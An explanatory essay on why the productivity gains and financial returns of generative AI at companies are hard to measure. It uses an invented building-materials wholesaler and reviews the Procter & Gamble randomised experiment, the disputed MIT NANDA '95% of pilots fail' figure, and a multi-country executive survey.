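At the invented building-materials wholesaler, a sales clerk used to need 60 minutes to write a complicated quotation. With the AI assistant, she finishes a draft in 30 minutes and spends another 15 checking it. This saves her 15 minutes per quotation, a quarter of the original time. Quotations took up a tenth of her working week, so she saves 2.5% of her working time, or one hour in a 40-hour week.

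If all 180 employees who use the assistant in a typical week saved an hour each, the total would equal four and a half full-time jobs, or about 1.1% of the working time of the 400 office staff. But the wage bill would stay the same. The wholesaler can't easily do without four people, because the time is saved in single hours spread over many departments. The company benefits financially only if it uses the time to sell more, leaves a vacancy unfilled or stops paying for outside help.

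Faster work can also pile up at the next step. The sales team used to write 40 quotations a day, and the colleague who checks the prices can check 45. If the team now writes 60, only 45 reach customers and the queue grows by 15 a day. The team writes 50% more quotations, but the company sends out only 12.5% more.

The benefit also depends on how employees use the time AI saves them. A clerk with a free hour might phone a customer whose delivery went wrong, or she might go home on time. The call could save an important account, but nobody would record it as a benefit of AI.

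The wholesaler also has no baseline, because nobody timed quotations before it bought the assistant. Asking staff in June how long the work took in December gives only a rough answer. Some may already have been using a private chatbot then, in which case the "before" figure would already reflect AI use. This could be common, since Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) report in *The GenAI Divide* that employees at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription.

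A head of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company said it was hard to make the case for a tool that only helped the team work faster, asking "how do I quantify that impact?" Savings on outside suppliers are easier to show because invoices shrink or stop. Some of the companies in the report said they saved between $2 million and $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing.

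The difficulty of measuring benefits can influence where companies spend on AI. When Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending between departments, sales and marketing got the largest share. The researchers attribute this partly to how easily those departments can count results, such as product demonstrations. They give the share as about 50% in one part of their report and about 70% in another, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

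### A randomised experiment at Procter & Gamble

Interviews can't easily show whether AI improves people's work, because the people who use it most may have been better or keener workers to begin with. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) by randomly choosing which employees at Procter & Gamble, the American consumer goods company, worked with AI.

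The experiment took place between May and July 2024 in the baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care business units. The 826 participants worked in research and development or in commercial roles, and the analysis covers 791 of them. Each spent a day in an online workshop developing an idea, such as a new product, packaging or a way of presenting goods in shops, to meet a real need in their own unit.

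| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in pairs | 115 pairs | 126 pairs |

Every pair had one person from research and one from a commercial role, which is how the company normally staffs the early stage of product development. The AI groups used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts. Several evaluators then rated the proposals independently, and the best ones went to the heads of the business units.

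People working alone with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs working without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but people using AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. Participants also reported more positive emotions when they used AI than when they worked alone without it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to better initial ideas. AI did much less to help people choose the best of their ideas. Selection could therefore become a bottleneck, because a company that receives twice as many good proposals still has to decide which few to develop.

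Unlike the interviews in the case studies, the experiment includes groups without AI, which provide the baseline that the wholesaler lacks, and its result does not depend on participants correctly remembering how long something took or how good it was. The researchers told nobody that there were different groups, so people without AI had less reason to feel disadvantaged and make less effort.

The experiment is less informative about ordinary adoption. Participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, and the researchers gave them a suitable task and a day to work on it, neither of which a busy employee has. The AI groups also got training that the others did not, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. A company that only buys licences may see a smaller effect.

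The experiment also ended long before any product could reach a shop, so it can't show whether the better proposals led to higher sales. The apparent saving in staff is uncertain too. A pair uses two working days and one person with AI uses one, but the company gains the second day only if the other employee does something useful with it. Similar average ratings may also hide differences that matter later. For example, a researcher might notice that the factory can't make the proposed packaging.

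Four of the 11 researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which had an interest in a positive result. However, the team registered its main questions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

AI can do a specific task better than people and still make the teams that include it perform worse overall. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which this happened because trust and coordination suffered.

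### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on returns from generative AI also comes from *The GenAI Divide*. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), published in Fortune on 18 August, stated that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing", and other media repeated the figure widely. *The GenAI Divide* itself states in its summary that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", but its data support neither statement.

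The report came from NANDA, a project with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, its researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The 95% appears to come from a chart with these figures:

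| Share of organisations that had... | General chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tools | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented the tools successfully | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% failure figure comes from subtracting the 5% of organisations that succeeded with a custom tool from 100%. But 80% of the organisations had never piloted a custom tool, so they shouldn't be counted as failures. Among those that had, one in four succeeded, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out in February 2026. For general chatbots, the chart implies that four in five of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

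The chart counts organisations, not pilots, so one in four is not the success rate of pilots either. A company that ran ten pilots and kept one would count as a success. The interviewers asked each organisation how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many it now used at scale. A failure rate should be based on those answers, but the report does not give them.

It also defines success in several ways. In the chart, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The methods section defines success as use beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and says the researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot. The summary mentions pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool that saves a firm €50,000 a year could meet the first two definitions but not the third, and a tool that meets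 none of them may still have paid for itself.

Soon after MIT NANDA published its study, Wharton professor Kevin Werbach wrote that "unsuccessful" explicitly "does not mean 'zero returns'" (quoted in Raynovich, 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*). He could find no further support for the 95% figure and called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

The timing also counted against slow projects. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to finish by the end of 2024 to be judged six months later. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short to judge complex systems and that they may have understated the success rate.

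The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them, and one more success would have raised it by about two percentage points. The organisations were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error would understate the uncertainty.

Wiblin also objects that all four authors were developing or selling technology for AI agents. The report recommends such technology, including NANDA itself, as the remedy for failing pilots. This is a good reason to want to see the data, though it doesn't prove that the figures are wrong. Tod Machover, the faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, later described the report as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. The report is labelled "Preliminary Findings", but few people who repeated the 95% figure mentioned this.

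Some critics of the report overstated the evidence for success. Wiblin concludes that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the chart also counts a remark about higher productivity as success. Raynovich answers the report with a database of more than 130 companies that describe gains from AI, and admits that it favours successes. Companies rarely publish case studies of tools they have abandoned. The report's weaknesses therefore don't show that most pilots succeed.

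Different definitions can also produce opposite headlines. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the 95% figure with the headline of an October 2025 Wharton report that 75% of enterprises already had positive returns. A tool that costs €100,000 and brings in €101,000 has a positive return, but few people would call its effect marked.

Challapally and colleagues write that general chatbots like ChatGPT mainly improve individual productivity, not company profits. Wiblin finds this odd and compares such a tool to a faster van for a delivery driver, which ought to give the employer a chance to earn more. But the employer gains only if there are more parcels to deliver or it can pay the driver for fewer hours; otherwise the driver just finishes earlier.

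### What executives had noticed by January 2026

A much larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives a better picture of companies as a whole. It covered executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany helped recruit them, and Macquarie University ran the Australian part. The respondents were unpaid in the American and British surveys, and staff had checked by telephone that they held their positions.

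| | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | No effect on employment in past three years | Expected effect on productivity in next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 89% | +2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 89% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 95% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 81% | +0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | Over 90% | +1.4% |

The 89% includes firms that didn't use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect on productivity, about 16% of the firms that did use AI must have reported one, which is still a small minority. The survey also covers more than generative AI, since firms could name robots, autonomous vehicles or other machine learning. Only 41% generated text with language models.

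On average, executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and had hardly changed employment. The productivity figure is only approximate, because executives chose between five categories and the researchers counted every small effect (less than 5%) as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. If the 11% of firms that reported an effect had all chosen a small gain, this method would give an average of about 0.28%, even if each firm's gain was really 1% and the true average was 0.11%.

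Respondents who answer "no effect" may also mean only that they haven't noticed one. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, so the 180 hours the wholesaler saved would raise it only if the company sold more or employed fewer people. Even if productivity did rise by 1%, the managing director would struggle to notice in a year when a slump in house building cut sales by 8%.

The effects were probably small in any case, because people didn't use AI very much. Employees in a separate American survey from December 2025 used it for about 1.8 hours a week. If each of those hours replaced an hour and a half of ordinary work, they would save 0.9 hours a week, a little over 2% of a 40-hour week. Checking, bottlenecks and time spent elsewhere would reduce that saving.

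Executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, with the largest cuts in Britain (1.4%) and the United States (1.2%). In Britain, about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which is one way that saved hours can lower costs. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

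These executives have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Yotzov and colleagues take this as a reason for confidence, but the executives have no similar record of predicting a new technology's effect over three years, which is harder. British executives' expectations also changed quickly, from a productivity gain of 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% by the end of that year.

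Other research supports the finding that total employment had changed little. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Danish study that found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment up to 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also surveyed executives and found little sign of an overall decline in jobs in the near term. They did find a shift from routine clerical roles towards skilled technical ones, which can change a company's workforce considerably without changing its headcount.

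Some evidence on productivity comes from whole industries. In *Mind the Gap*, Blandin, Deming and colleagues (2026) combine surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States from 2025 and 2026. They find that AI saves many workers a meaningful amount of time and that productivity has recently grown faster in industries that use more AI. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Higher productivity could instead lead firms to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive British firms were more likely to use it, perhaps because they have more money and staff for trying new tools.

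It may also be too early for larger gains to show. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that found companies had to experiment, invest and reorganise before they got much value from earlier technologies. At the wholesaler, reorganising could simply mean training a second person to check prices. Until then, customers will still receive 45 quotations a day, however quickly the sales team writes them.
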